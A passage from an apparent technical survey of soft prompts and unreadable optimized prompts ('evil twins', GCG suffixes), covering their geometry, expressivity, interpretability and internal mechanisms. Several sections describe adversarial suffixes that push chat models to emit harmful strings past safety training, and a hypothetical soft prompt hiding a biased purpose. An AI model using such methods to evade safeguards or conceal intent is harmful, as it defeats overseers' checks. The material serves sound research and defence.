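Geometry explains part of this. Each token is the nearest one for a whole region of the embedding space, so every vector in that region reads as the same token. Khashabi and colleagues measured nearness by dot product, so even a large change in a vector's length doesn't change its reading. If two tokens have the embeddings $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, the vectors $(0.9, 0.1)$ and $(9, 1)$ both read as the first token. Depth explains the rest, because a network with many layers can turn small differences at its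 input into large ones at its output.

The experiment shows that misleading prompts exist, but not that ordinary training produces them, because the search started at the embeddings of the chosen text and the loss kept it nearby. When the nearest tokens differed from the chosen text by a word, the new word sometimes related to the task, such as "terrible" in a prompt for grading films or "Category" in one for sorting news. The nearest tokens can therefore contain a hint, but they are unreliable, particularly if whoever trained the prompt had a reason to hide its purpose. Khashabi and colleagues imagine a company selling a soft prompt that ranks job applications. Its nearest tokens could describe fair ranking while the vectors penalized a minority group.

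### What a prefix can change in attention

If the words near a soft prompt don't explain its effect, the computation might. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, worked out what a prefix does in a single attention layer. Let $s_{ij}$ be the score between the query at position $i$ and the key at position $j$. Without a prefix, position $i$ gives position $j$ the weight

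$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_r e^{s_{ir}}}$$

and the head's output at $i$ is $t_i = \sum_j a_{ij} W_V x_j$, where $x_j$ is the vector at position $j$ and $W_V$ is the matrix that produces values. Now add one prefix vector $p$ at position 0. Its score joins the denominator, but the numerators for the other positions stay the same:

$$a'_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{s_{i0}} + \sum_r e^{s_{ir}}} = (1 - a'_{i0})\,a_{ij}$$

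The new output is therefore

$$t'_i = a'_{i0}\,W_V\,p + (1 - a'_{i0})\,t_i$$

Suppose a head gives three words 60%, 30% and 10% of its attention, and a prefix then takes half of the total. The words now get 30%, 15% and 5%, so the first still gets twice as much as the second. The prefix also adds the vector $W_V\,p$ to the output, and the text affects how much of this vector the head adds but not its direction. With several prefix vectors, the direction of the added part can vary within the space that their value vectors span. But in the prefixes that Petrov and colleagues examined, heads divided their attention among the prefix positions in nearly the same way for every input, so the direction hardly varied.

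Softmax always gives the prefix some weight, so choosing the right vector can't simply switch the prefix off. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) proves that for a single-head network, no prefix leaves the output unchanged on every input. It also confirms that a soft prompt acts in the first layer exactly as a one-layer prefix does, so the derivation covers both.

Petrov and colleagues trained a one-layer, one-head model to sort numbers in ascending order, which it did with 91% accuracy. Retraining all its weights taught it to sort in descending order with 85% accuracy, but training only a prefix gave 0%. The head had learned to attend to the smallest numbers first, and no prefix could reverse that. Another model had learned four tasks (sorting in ascending order, sorting in descending order, adding one and adding two), with nothing in the input to indicate which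 one to do. A single prefix vector got it to do the chosen task with 90% to 98% accuracy.

A deeper model trained on the same four tasks could also combine tasks. With a learned prefix, it sorted numbers and then added one with 93% accuracy. It reached only 1% on replacing each number with the number of times it occurred, which requires skills the original tasks never taught. Low-rank adaptation, which makes a small change to the weights, reached 92% on this counting task with as many trained parameters as a prefix that scored 0%, so a lack of parameters can't explain the prefix's failure. Petrov and colleagues conclude that prefixes bring out or combine skills a model already has. They draw the same conclusion about adversarial prompts, whose success suggests to them that safety training hides unwanted skills without removing them.

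### Limits of the result in deep models

A first-layer prefix changes the vectors that the second layer receives, so it can change attention there. Petrov and colleagues derive the effect for two attention layers with nothing between them. Write $\alpha_i$ for the share of attention that position $i$ gives the prefix in the first layer, $\mu$ for the prefix's value vector $W_V\,p$, and $H$ for the matrix with which the second layer compares two positions. Apart from a constant factor, the second layer's score is

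$$\alpha_i\alpha_j\,\mu^\top H\mu + \alpha_j(1-\alpha_i)\,t_i^\top H\mu + \alpha_i(1-\alpha_j)\,\mu^\top H t_j + (1-\alpha_i)(1-\alpha_j)\,t_i^\top H t_j$$

The last term is the original score, scaled down. The third term can raise the score of a particular kind of word, so a prefix can redirect attention. Unlike retraining the weights, adding a prefix can't change $H$, which determines how the content of one position matches the content of another. Real models put MLPs between the attention layers, which makes a prefix's effect harder to predict.

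*PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) reports that prefixes significantly changed the attention patterns of large language models, and that longer prefixes changed them more. This is compatible with the derivation, which only fixes the ratios of attention among the text's own positions within one layer. But it casts doubt on rigid attention as the reason prefix tuning performs poorly on real tasks, and the paper rejects that explanation. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) provides other evidence that soft prompts are limited. It studied a network trained to predict flips of coins with random biases. Soft prompts consistently improved the network's predictions on new targets, but could not adapt it optimally to a mixture of just two coins.

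The most important gap for adversarial prompts concerns position. A prefix comes before the user's text, so its vectors can't depend on that text in any layer. When a soft prompt or token string comes after the request, as an adversarial suffix does, its vectors in deeper layers can depend on the request. Petrov and colleagues say that their result need not hold for prompts placed this way.

### Getting a model to describe its own soft prompt

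A model that acts on a soft prompt might also be able to describe it in words. Ramati, Gottesman and Geva (2024) tested this with activation patching in *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts*. They ran a soft prompt through Llama 2 7B and copied the resulting vectors from one layer into placeholder positions in another prompt, which listed descriptions of several unrelated tasks. The model then continued the list. For a soft prompt trained on film reviews, it generated "Identify the sentiment of a text: positive or negative". Soft prompts that performed better on their tasks also produced better descriptions.

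The InSPEcT method could also reveal flaws in soft prompts. Some prompts had learned shortcuts from a biased dataset, and words linked to those shortcuts appeared in the descriptions of the prompts. The model's predictions tended to lean towards the class associated with such a word when one appeared, but showed no lean on average when none did.

InSPEcT's results depend heavily on which layers the vectors are taken from and inserted into. *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts* (Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill, 2026) reports that most of the 1,024 possible combinations in Llama 3.1 8B gave nonsense. Even with the best setting found, InSPEcT translated a soft prompt for classifying medicines as a link to a grammar website. Kongsomjit and colleagues instead trained a copy of the model to translate soft prompts into text, using 539 tasks with written instructions. When used as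 prompts for tasks outside that training set, its translations scored 0.22 on a measure of overlap with the correct answers. That was about 32% of the soft prompts' score, compared with 13% for InSPEcT's translations.

That 32% may be close to the most a task description can achieve here. The human-written instructions scored only about 0.2 on the training tasks, so most of the soft prompts' advantage came from something the instructions didn't contain. Kongsomjit and colleagues likewise say their translator learned to state what a task is, not how a soft prompt solves it. The translator can also write a fluent description of the wrong task. For a soft prompt that graded films on a five-step scale, it described labelling posts as invitations, retweets or information.

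Another option is to ask the model what the vector means. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained a single new embedding and used it as a made-up word in requests of the form "Give me a ___ answer." They then gave Gemma 3 4B a questionnaire about the word, had Gemini 2.5 Flash write a description from its answers, and measured whether the behaviour returned when the description replaced the word. Over seven behaviours, including flattery, brevity and wrong answers, the trained words closed 92% of the gap between the model's normal behaviour and the training examples, and the descriptions closed 83%. Because Gemini wrote the descriptions, this result somewhat overstates Gemma's self-knowledge. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that for at least one behaviour, frequent use of the word "like", Gemini drew on the style of Gemma's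 answers.

Some descriptions worked for reasons no person would guess. Gemma generated "lack" as a synonym for a word trained to produce one-sentence answers. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its average reply from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median reply of Gemini 2.5 Flash from 37 sentences to 4, although nobody had trained the original word on that model. Replacing the trained word with its description is a good test of whether the description has the right effect, but a description can pass without making sense to people.

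The way a soft prompt is placed in the sentence during training seems to strongly affect how the model describes it. In the Gemma experiment with "Be concise.", four vectors placed before the user's message nearly matched the instruction's effect on the output, closing 97% of the difference. Yet when asked what they meant, the model gave answers such as "Rewrite." Training the vectors inside frames such as "Be ___" and "Please ___" closed 99% of the difference, and the model then described them as "Be concise." When asked about a prompt trained to produce Spanish, the model answered in Spanish if the prompt had been trained without a frame, but in English, "Please respond in Spanish," if it had been trained with one. The experiment covered only two written instructions and one other target behaviour.

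Direct questions have worked less well in models that read images. According to *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026), such a model treated its soft tokens as the nearest text token, usually the blank space that training had started from. An indirect method had the model describe images with the soft prompt active, then summarized the descriptions into a written prompt. The same procedure without a soft prompt scored only 0.3 points lower on average.

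### Exploiting a model or instructing it

Bailey and colleagues consider the failure to interpret soft prompts dangerous, since someone could manipulate a deployed model with vectors that nobody can read. *Soft Prompts for Evaluation* (2025) acknowledges that soft prompts can be seen as adversarial exploits and uses this property, training them to measure how easily a model can be made to show a behaviour. The interpretation of the result depends on whether the soft prompt drew out an ability the model already had or supplied the ability itself.

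In an extreme case, the prompt supplies everything. Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, proved that a one-layer attention network with random, untrained weights can approximate any function in a broad class if it gets the right soft prompt. They start from known values $y_i$ of the function at points $x_i$ and build one prompt vector for each point. Attention from a new input $x$ to these vectors then falls off with distance, so the network outputs approximately

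$$\hat f(x) = \frac{\sum_i e^{-\lVert x - x_i\rVert^2/2h^2}\,y_i}{\sum_i e^{-\lVert x - x_i\rVert^2/2h^2}}$$

This is an average of the known values, weighted toward nearby points, and $h$ sets how quickly a point's influence fades with distance. It is consistent with the derivation by Petrov and colleagues, because the whole answer comes from the part that the prefix adds. An untrained network has no skills for a prompt to bring out, so the information about the function must be in the prompt. Results for specially built networks support the same conclusion, though *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (2025) notes that such proofs don't show that training could find the prefix. A short prompt for a trained language model is a very different case, but success with a soft prompt is still weaker evidence of what the model knew than success with a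 few real words.

In the sorting experiments, the prefix seems to act more like an instruction. The attention layer's activations at the end of the input did not indicate which of the four tasks the model would do until a prefix was added. They then formed a separate cluster for each task, as if the prefix had selected a task the model could already do.

The Gemma experiment suggests that both can happen in the same model. It used sparse autoencoders to compare the soft prompts with the written instruction. "Be concise." activated 532 features in a middle layer. The ordinary soft prompt shared only 5 of them, mostly features that respond to anomalies and noise, and the autoencoder reconstructed its activations about 50 times worse than those of random tokens. The framed version shared 36, including features for brevity and summaries. By this measure, the ordinary prompt worked by pushing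 the model into states that text rarely produces. Some defences train models to withstand this sort of disturbance. The framed prompt came closer to an instruction, but it shared less than 7% of the written one's features while having nearly the same effect on the output.

Making prompts readable may also make them less effective. In *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts*, Patel, Wang and colleagues (2025) added interpretability to the training objective of two prompt-search methods, using GPT-2, and found that task performance fell. In the much newer Gemma, the framed prompt for "Be concise." matched the instruction's effect at least as well as the ordinary prompt did. For a literary persona produced by altering the model's activations, the framed prompt did worse, closing 66% of the difference in output, compared with 76% for the ordinary one.

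### How much more vectors can express than tokens

A single token placed before the user's text can take only as many values as the vocabulary has entries. With a vocabulary of three tokens, there are 27 ways to assign a one-token reply to each possible one-token question, but a one-token prompt can select at most three of them. Petrov and colleagues proved that a suitably built transformer lets one soft vector select any of the 27, because the vector's coordinates can hold the whole list of replies. They also found that LLaMA 7B gave 24,426 different completions when prompted with each of its 32,000 tokens alone. Varying one vector instead produced 46,812 different ten-token completions, without an exhaustive search.

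Making token prompts longer doesn't fully make up for this. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, proved that for some sets of questions, token prompts of reasonable length cannot steer any transformer to every possible set of answers. If a prompt is much shorter than the answer, its average influence fades as the answer goes on. If it is much longer, it outweighs the question, and the model tends to give the same answer to all questions that share a length and last token. Soft prompts are less limited because their vectors can take values that no token embedding has. In Hsu and Lai's construction, for example, the vectors must grow larger as the prompt gets longer and the approximation finer.

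Token prompts are also harder to search for. Yu and colleagues showed that deciding whether a good enough one exists is NP-complete, which means no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Training a soft prompt and rounding each vector to its nearest token can fail as a way around this search because, as the waywardness results show, the rounded text may have nothing to do with what the vectors did. GCG avoids this failure by testing its candidates as strings of real tokens.

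## Unreadable prompts that act like ordinary instructions

A suffix that gets a chat model to answer a harmful request may act as an instruction, or it may only interfere with the refusal. Testing with harmless target outputs distinguishes these possibilities, because there is no refusal to interfere with. If an unreadable string makes a model explain how stars form, the string must be acting as a request.

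### Measuring whether two prompts do the same thing

Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, searched for unreadable substitutes for everyday prompts. They judged a substitute by its replies and ignored its wording. A prompt $p$ gives each possible reply $d$ a probability $P(d \mid p)$. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between an original prompt $p^*$ and a candidate $p$ is

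$$d_{KL}(p^* \,\|\, p) = \mathbb{E}_{d \sim P(\cdot \mid p^*)}\left[\log P(d \mid p^*) - \log P(d \mid p)\right]$$

This is the average drop in a reply's log-probability when the candidate replaces the original prompt. It is zero only if each reply is as likely under one prompt as under the other. Suppose the original prompt has two possible replies, with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and a candidate gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The divergence is then $0.8\ln(0.8/0.6) + 0.2\ln(0.2/0.4)$, or about 0.09.

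A real model has too many possible replies to list, so Melamed and colleagues sampled 100 replies to the original prompt. The term $\log P(d \mid p^*)$ is the same for every candidate prompt, so the search can ignore it and look for the prompt that makes those 100 replies most likely. GCG can do this with one small change, which is to sum its usual loss over the 100 replies.

The team did this for 100 everyday instructions on Vicuna 7B, a chat model derived from Llama 2. They also showed GPT-4 the reply to each instruction and asked it to guess the prompt. When GCG started from arbitrary tokens, its prompts matched the originals about as well as GPT-4's guesses did. When it started from GPT-4's guess, it improved on the guess 92% of the time. For "Describe the star formation process.", GPT-4 guessed "What leads to the creation of new stars?", and GCG reduced the divergence from 16.3 to 4.4.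 The optimized prompt was a run of word fragments in two alphabets, with "of stars" the only easily readable phrase. Melamed and colleagues call such a prompt an evil twin because it works like the original but people can't make sense of it.

These figures apply to whole replies. In a 100-token reply, a divergence of 4.4 makes each token about 4% less likely on average, and 16.3 makes it about 15% less likely. The measure also counts differences in length, tone and layout, so a sensible question can score badly. GPT-4 also had to guess the original prompts without seeing them, and its guesses lost details. For example, it turned "Name two ways to aerate soil." into "How can I aerate soil in my garden?" The experiment therefore shows that an unreadable prompt can match an instruction very closely, but not that it would match it more closely than a careful paraphrase.

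The twins don't need foreign scripts or odd symbols to work. When Melamed and colleagues removed about 15,000 of the 32,000 tokens from the search, keeping only those that occur in a body of English text, the new twins matched the originals about as well as before. Rewarding the search for fluent text usually made the match worse, with the plain search producing the closer twin in 70% of cases.

Evil twins also transfer to other models. The team gave 100 twins made for Vicuna 7B to other models and had GPT-4 rate whether each reply answered the original prompt. Vicuna 7B itself earned the top rating on 71, Gemini Pro on 75, GPT-4 on 62 and Claude 3 Haiku on 36. This suggests that the twins contain recognizable pieces of the request, which a stronger model can put together at least as well as Vicuna. If the twins instead exploited quirks in Vicuna's weights, Gemini Pro should have done much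 worse. Starting the search from GPT-4's readable guess would have helped keep such pieces in the twins.

### Do all the tokens matter?

Melamed and colleagues tested whether a few meaningful tokens drive the output while the rest are padding. They replaced one token at a time among the first six with a special token for unknown text, then measured the divergence from the intact prompt. The divergence was generally greater for the twins than for the readable originals. In Pythia, Vicuna and Phi-2, very few of the twins' tokens could change without any effect.

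How much order mattered varied by model. In the Pythia models, shuffling almost always damaged the original prompt more than its twin. There was no clear difference in Vicuna, and in Mistral 7B the twin was usually more sensitive.

Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, reached a different view by deleting tokens. They took passages from Wikipedia, let a model continue each one, and searched for a ten-token prompt that produced exactly the same continuation. They removed tokens from that prompt one at a time for as long as the continuation stayed the same. In Pythia 6.9B, 73% of the prompts had at least one removable token, and about 20% of all tokens were removable. Digits, punctuation, code fragments and other non-linguistic material made up 47% of the removable tokens and 24% of the others.

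The last token could almost never be removed, and nearly any replacement for it ruined the continuation. It usually formed a natural pair with the first word the model wrote. Most pairs of neighbouring tokens inside the prompts never occur in Pythia's training data, but the pairs at this boundary were about as common as those in ordinary text. Most of the models in the study are base models, which continue whatever text they receive. In a chat model, template tokens follow the prompt, so the prompt's last token may matter less.

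Rakotonirina and colleagues tried 10,000 replacements for each token left after pruning, and divided the tokens into keywords and fillers. Keywords had few working replacements, often related in meaning, such as "Irish" for "Ireland", while fillers had many unrelated ones, although the prompt still needed some token in that place. In one prompt, replacing "Phoenix" with "Toronto" changed the continuation from the largest city in Arizona to the largest city in Canada and left the rest of the sentence the same, so the token seems to have contributed its ordinary meaning.

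The two studies disagree less about replacement than they seem to. On average, 303 of the 10,000 replacements for a token left the continuation unchanged, and for half of the tokens 15 or fewer did. A random replacement would therefore be harmless only about 3% of the time. Melamed and colleagues used one fixed replacement, which would usually cause damage even when it replaced a filler token. Replacing a token removes its information, as deletion does, but also adds something new that may change the output.

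The measures also differ. In the earlier example with two replies, changing the probabilities from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.6 and 0.4 raises the divergence, but the same reply remains the most likely. If deleting a token had this effect, Rakotonirina and colleagues would call the token removable, while Melamed and colleagues would count it as having an influence.

The search tasks may also differ in how many tokens they require. Rakotonirina and colleagues fixed the prompt length at ten tokens, and each prompt had to produce only one continuation, averaging about eight tokens, so some of the prompt tokens may have been unnecessary. An evil twin has to fit 100 replies at once. The choice of model also matters, but it can't explain the whole difference because both teams studied Pythia. Pruning shortened 86% of the prompts for Pythia 12B but only 27% for OLMo 7B Instruct, the one instruction-tuned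 model that Rakotonirina and colleagues tested.

They also pruned the original Wikipedia passages, removing 61% of their tokens on average without changing the continuation. Optimized prompts therefore depended on a larger share of their tokens than natural text did, which agrees with Melamed and colleagues. The comparison isn't quite fair, since the passages were about four times as long and had more tokens to spare. Still, the result shows that models ignore much of what people write. *Evolving Prompts In-Context* (2025) found that pruning clear worked examples into near-gibberish can even improve performance. In their 2025 paper, Melamed and colleagues found that natural and optimized prompts depend on nouns and punctuation to a similar degree, although the two produce distinguishable activations.

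Neither study supports treating an optimized prompt as a bag of words, where order doesn't matter. When Rakotonirina and colleagues shuffled every token except the last, the average overlap between the new and original continuations fell to 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. They suspect that short sequences, such as the pieces of a single word, have to stay together.

### Gibberish that produces an exact sentence

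In *Talking Nonsense*, Cherepanova and Zou (2024) searched for prompts that make a chat model write a particular sentence word for word. This is a stricter goal than for evil twins, which only have to produce the right kind of reply. They ran GCG with 20-token prompts on Vicuna and Llama 2 models, using 800 target sentences from Wikipedia, news headlines, company emails and a collection of harmful strings.

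Success depended heavily on the target. With Vicuna 7B, the search succeeded for 66% of the Wikipedia sentences and 35% of the emails. It succeeded for 91% of targets with up to ten tokens and for fewer than 20% of those with more than 22. When the target was a random string of tokens, under 3% of searches worked. GCG therefore can't make a model write arbitrary text, and it works best when the model already assigns the target a fairly high probability.

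Harmful strings were the easiest targets for all four models, with success rates of 81% for Vicuna 7B and 55% for Llama 2 7B. Cherepanova and Zou suggest that safety training doesn't extend to such unusual prompts. But the harmful strings were also among the most predictable texts for the models, which would have made them easier to produce. The comparison shows that safety training didn't make these targets harder to reach than ordinary ones, but it doesn't show how much the training lowered the success rate.

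In Llama 2, the gibberish often made the target sentence more likely than a plain request to repeat it did, but in Vicuna the plain request usually worked better. Cherepanova and Zou think this might be because Vicuna was trained on conversations that users had shared.

The prompts contained clues to the kind of text they produced. Those for Wikipedia sentences often included "wiki" or "Wikipedia", although neither word appeared in any target. Prompts for headlines sometimes included "news" or "title". On average, only about two of the 20 tokens came from the target sentence, and prompts with more of them weren't significantly more likely to succeed. The prompts were slightly more orderly than random strings and much less orderly than natural text, as measured by how well each token predicts the next.

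The prompts were also very fragile. Removing or replacing one random token broke more than 70% of the successful prompts, and changing two or more broke over 90%. This roughly matches the pruning results. If a fifth of the tokens are removable, deleting one at random should break about four prompts in five. Cherepanova and Zou propose removing all punctuation as a simple defence, since doing so broke 97% of the prompts. This doesn't prove that punctuation has a special role, because removing it usually deletes several tokens at once, and almost any change of that size breaks the prompt.

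Cherepanova and Zou also tested GCG on a version of Llama 2 7B that other researchers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. GCG could still make it write 36% of a set of sentences about the books, compared with 66% for the original model. Some knowledge may have survived the training, but searching for a prompt that produces an exact sentence can also put part of the answer into the prompt.

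### Rewriting facts as unreadable text

A prompt that produces one known sentence may work only for that sentence. An unreadable string would give stronger evidence of meaning if it let a model answer questions that weren't considered during the search. Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) built their search around this idea in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*.

They start with a readable sentence $S$ and look for a string $x$ from which models can reconstruct it:

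$$S' = \arg\max_x \sum_{M}\sum_{t} \log P_M(S \mid x, t)$$

Here $M$ runs over the models in the search and $t$ over reconstruction tasks, such as translating the string into natural language. The search starts with the words of $S$ in random order, with special characters scattered among them. The method then uses each model's gradients to generate candidate token swaps. Because the models have different tokenizers, it converts every candidate back to plain text before scoring it with all the models. It keeps the candidate with the best total score.

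The search used Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. When Duan and colleagues asked for a translation, the models recovered the exact original in 56% of cases on one test set and 66% on the other.

The first set contains 100 short facts about invented companies and people, so a model can't answer from memory. One fact is that EcoGardens launched a sustainable packaging initiative, and the questions ask which company did this and what it launched. The second set has 100 fairly easy problems from GSM8K, a collection of school arithmetic problems. In both sets, the facts are unreadable but the question is in plain English. For comparison, the team also tested the shuffled text that the search started from.

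| Models | Facts: natural | Facts: shuffled | Facts: unreadable | Arithmetic: natural | Arithmetic: shuffled | Arithmetic: unreadable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two used in the search, mean | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.31 |
| Five others, mean | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.97 | 0.73 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.53 |

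The unreadable text worked much better than the shuffled text, even in models not used in the search. On arithmetic, the unreadable text gave those models about 61% of the accuracy they had with natural text, compared with 42% for the two models used in the search. As with Gemini Pro and the evil twins, how capable a model is seems to matter more than whether the search used it.

Base models could use the strings too, so the ability doesn't come only from chat training. After eight worked examples in ordinary English, the base version of Llama 3 8B solved 42% of the unreadable problems and 87% of the natural ones.

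### Training on unreadable instructions

Duan and colleagues next asked whether a model could learn to follow instructions from examples in which the instructions were unreadable. They used LIMA, a set of 1,000 carefully written instructions with answers. They first had GPT-4 shorten the instructions, because the search couldn't handle long ones. The search then made an unreadable version of each, while the answers stayed in plain English. As controls, they trained other models on the same answers, with either random tokens or nothing in place of the instructions.

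In a test where GPT-4o chose the better of two replies, models trained on unreadable instructions won about half of their comparisons with models trained on readable ones: 49.8% for Llama 3 8B, 47.1% for Gemma 2 9B and 52.2% for Llama 3 70B. On MixEval, a collection of questions with known answers, Llama 3 70B scored 0.760 after readable training and 0.748 after unreadable training. With random or empty instructions, it scored about 0.63.

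The gap in the 70B model shows that the unreadable instructions contributed something the answers alone did not. In Gemma, though, training with empty instructions gave 0.582, close to the 0.605 from both readable and unreadable instructions. Much of what a model learns from LIMA seems to come from seeing good answers, so a near tie between readable and unreadable instructions is weaker evidence that the unreadable ones carry meaning than it first appears.

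In a second training experiment, four models trained on 1,333 unreadable arithmetic problems solved an average of 31.8% of new unreadable problems. They solved 20.6% when trained on the readable versions instead, and fewer than 15% when trained with random or empty ones. The unreadable strings must therefore share patterns that a model can learn to read better. Similarly, *Scaling Makes It Possible* (2026) reports that Llama 3.2 3B could learn languages with heavily altered grammar as long as the text kept all of its semantic information.

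### Reading the text or recovering keywords

Gibberish can change a model's performance without conveying anything about the task. In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) searched for prompts unrelated to the questions that followed. Some were readable, and others were mostly meaningless characters with just enough English to set the answer format. On a hard science test, Qwen3.5-27B scored 55% with the gibberish and 41% with the best general-purpose prompt tested. But when the aim was to make the model always choose option A, the gibberish succeeded only 57% of the time, while a readable but irrelevant prompt succeeded nearly 100% of the time. The gradient search in *Talking Nonsense* found gibberish that made models produce exact sentences, so Batorski and colleagues go too far in concluding that such specific control requires a coherent text. Their result is still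 a good reason to prefer tests with specific content over general gains in accuracy.

The invented facts are specific, but they are a poor test of understanding because Duan and colleagues scored the answers by looking for exact keywords, which often remain in the unreadable text. A model asked which company launched something could do well by picking out the only name. Keywords alone aren't quite enough, because the five other models scored only 0.54 on the shuffled version, which contains all the original words. The search must have made the words easier to use, perhaps by restoring some of their order or adding cues to reconstruct the text. The unreadable version of the EcoGardens sentence, for instance, includes the words "sentence", "grammar" and "Parse".

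Arithmetic problems are harder to answer without working out how the words relate. One problem says that Carly collected 7 starfish with 5 arms each and one seastar with 14 arms. The total number of arms, 49, isn't in the text, so a model has to match each number to the right thing to find it. The mean score of 0.54, twice that of the shuffled text, is good evidence that models recover some of these relations. Still, a model may be guessing the most sensible arrangement, since starfish usually have 5 arms. A better test would use pairs of problems with the same words but different meanings, such as two that differ only in who gave apples to whom, so that a model couldn't choose between them by plausibility.

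Duan and colleagues offer another comparison as evidence against simple keyword recovery. They shortened each original problem to the 70% of tokens that most influenced the model. Llama 3 70B solved 24% of these shortened problems, compared with 75% of the unreadable ones. But deletion can remove facts needed for the answer. The shortened version of Carly's problem lacks the number 14, so it can't be solved, while the unreadable version still contains every number.

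Their account of how the models cope is close to keyword recovery with an extra step. They measured a token's importance as the change in the model's last-layer vector at the final position when the token is missing:

$$I(x_i) = \lVert f(x_{1:n}) - f(x_{1:n}\setminus x_i)\rVert_2$$

In Llama 3 8B, tokens from the original problem generally had high importance and the added tokens had low importance, so the model was filtering out much of the noise. Duan and colleagues propose that the model then uses the question to infer how the keywords fit together. As the model processed the question, its internal vectors became more similar to those it produced with the natural text. This similarity is weaker support for the proposal than it seems, because the question was the same in both runs, which should bring the vectors closer whether or not the model had reordered anything.

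Performance became much worse when the team barred the original tokens from the search, so the strings it found are better described as noisy versions of the original sentence than as a separate language. Capable models are good at repairing noisy text in general. *Unnatural Error Correction* (2023) found that GPT-4 could restore sentences with fully scrambled letters, removing 95% of the differences from the original, and could answer questions about scrambled passages nearly as well as normal ones. According to *Word Form Matters* (2025), models rebuild scrambled words mainly from the letters and use context less flexibly than people do. Scrambling letters is quite different from running a gradient search, but reading the resulting text requires a similar ability.

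Models can nevertheless understand a text without most of its original words. In *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language*, Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2026) asked models to compress documents into symbols, abbreviations and fragments of several languages, without using gradient search. The compressed versions had 14 to 22 times the perplexity of the originals, a standard measure of how hard a text is to predict, when scored by other language models. University students answered fewer questions correctly when they read the compressed versions, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy stayed high.

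How well one model could read another's compressed text depended on the pair. A DeepSeek model answered 94% of questions correctly from the original documents, 90% from compressed versions written by GPT-5.4 and 70% from those written by Kimi. Part of the difference may be due to how much each writer left out. These texts were written to preserve meaning, so they are better evidence of what models can read than of what a gradient search will find.

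## How models process unreadable prompts internally

A model can produce the same reply to two prompts through different internal computations, so replies alone can't show whether it processes an unreadable string the way it processes an instruction. Comparing the two first requires knowing what an ordinary instruction does inside the model, which researchers understand best for simple tasks with one-word answers.

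### Vectors that carry a task

Given "hot → cold, big → small, clean →", a model will usually continue with "dirty", although nothing in the prompt names the task. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the components that carry the task from the examples to the answer. For each task, they averaged every attention head's output at the last position over many such prompts. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer demonstrated anything, and put back one head's average at a time. The head's effect is the resulting rise in the probability of the correct answer:

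$$\mathrm{CIE}(a) = f(\tilde p \mid a := \bar a_t)[y] - f(\tilde p)[y]$$

Here $\tilde p$ is the shuffled prompt, $\bar a_t$ is the average output of head $a$ on task $t$, and $f(\cdot)[y]$ is the probability of the correct answer $y$. In GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, the team kept the ten heads with the largest average effect across tasks. A task's function vector is the sum of these heads' average outputs on that task.

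Adding this vector to the residual stream makes the model perform the task without any examples. On six tasks, GPT-J's accuracy rose from 5.5% to 57.5%, and Llama 2 70B's from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures cover only queries that each model gets right with ten examples, so they measure how much of an existing ability the vector brings out. The antonym vector also worked in ordinary prose. When GPT-J had to say what a word means, it gave an antonym 55% of the time with the vector and 1.5% without it.

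The effect drops sharply when the vector is added in the late layers. Todd and colleagues infer that it triggers a computation in the layers that follow rather than just adding the answer. They also used the model's output embeddings to convert the vectors into words. The vector for plurals gave plural nouns, but the words don't fully determine what a vector does. For each task, the team built a second vector that gave almost the same probabilities over the whole vocabulary. On capital cities, the original vector reached 83.2% accuracy and the second vector reached 29.0%.

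Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, studied explicit instructions, such as a request to answer in JSON. They ran each query with and without the instruction and averaged the difference in the residual stream at the last token:

$$v_\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(x^{+}_{i,\ell} - x_{i,\ell}\right)$$

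Here $x^{+}_{i,\ell}$ is the activation in layer $\ell$ with the instruction, and $x_{i,\ell}$ is the activation without it. When the prompt contained no formatting instruction, the four models produced the required format by accident about 10% of the time. Adding the direction raised this to about 30%, while written instructions gave 60% to 90%, so the direction captures only part of what an instruction does.

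An averaged direction can evidently represent what an instruction is about but lose the "not". Stolfo and colleagues found that the direction for "do not use this word" made the forbidden word more likely, so they had to subtract the direction for including the word instead. The strength of the steering is also hard to set. *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) adjusts it at every step of the reply, because a fixed strength can enforce the instruction but make the text worse.

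### How much readable prompts differ from each other

Readable prompts for the same task can produce different vectors, so there is no single vector to check an unreadable prompt against. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) extracted function vectors from short instructions such as "Map a country to its capital city" and compared them with vectors from examples. The instruction vectors raised accuracy without any prompt from below 20% to above 50% in the best models. However, of the 20 most important heads for each kind of prompt, only seven were shared in the Llama 3.2 3B models and four in the Llama 3.1 8B models.

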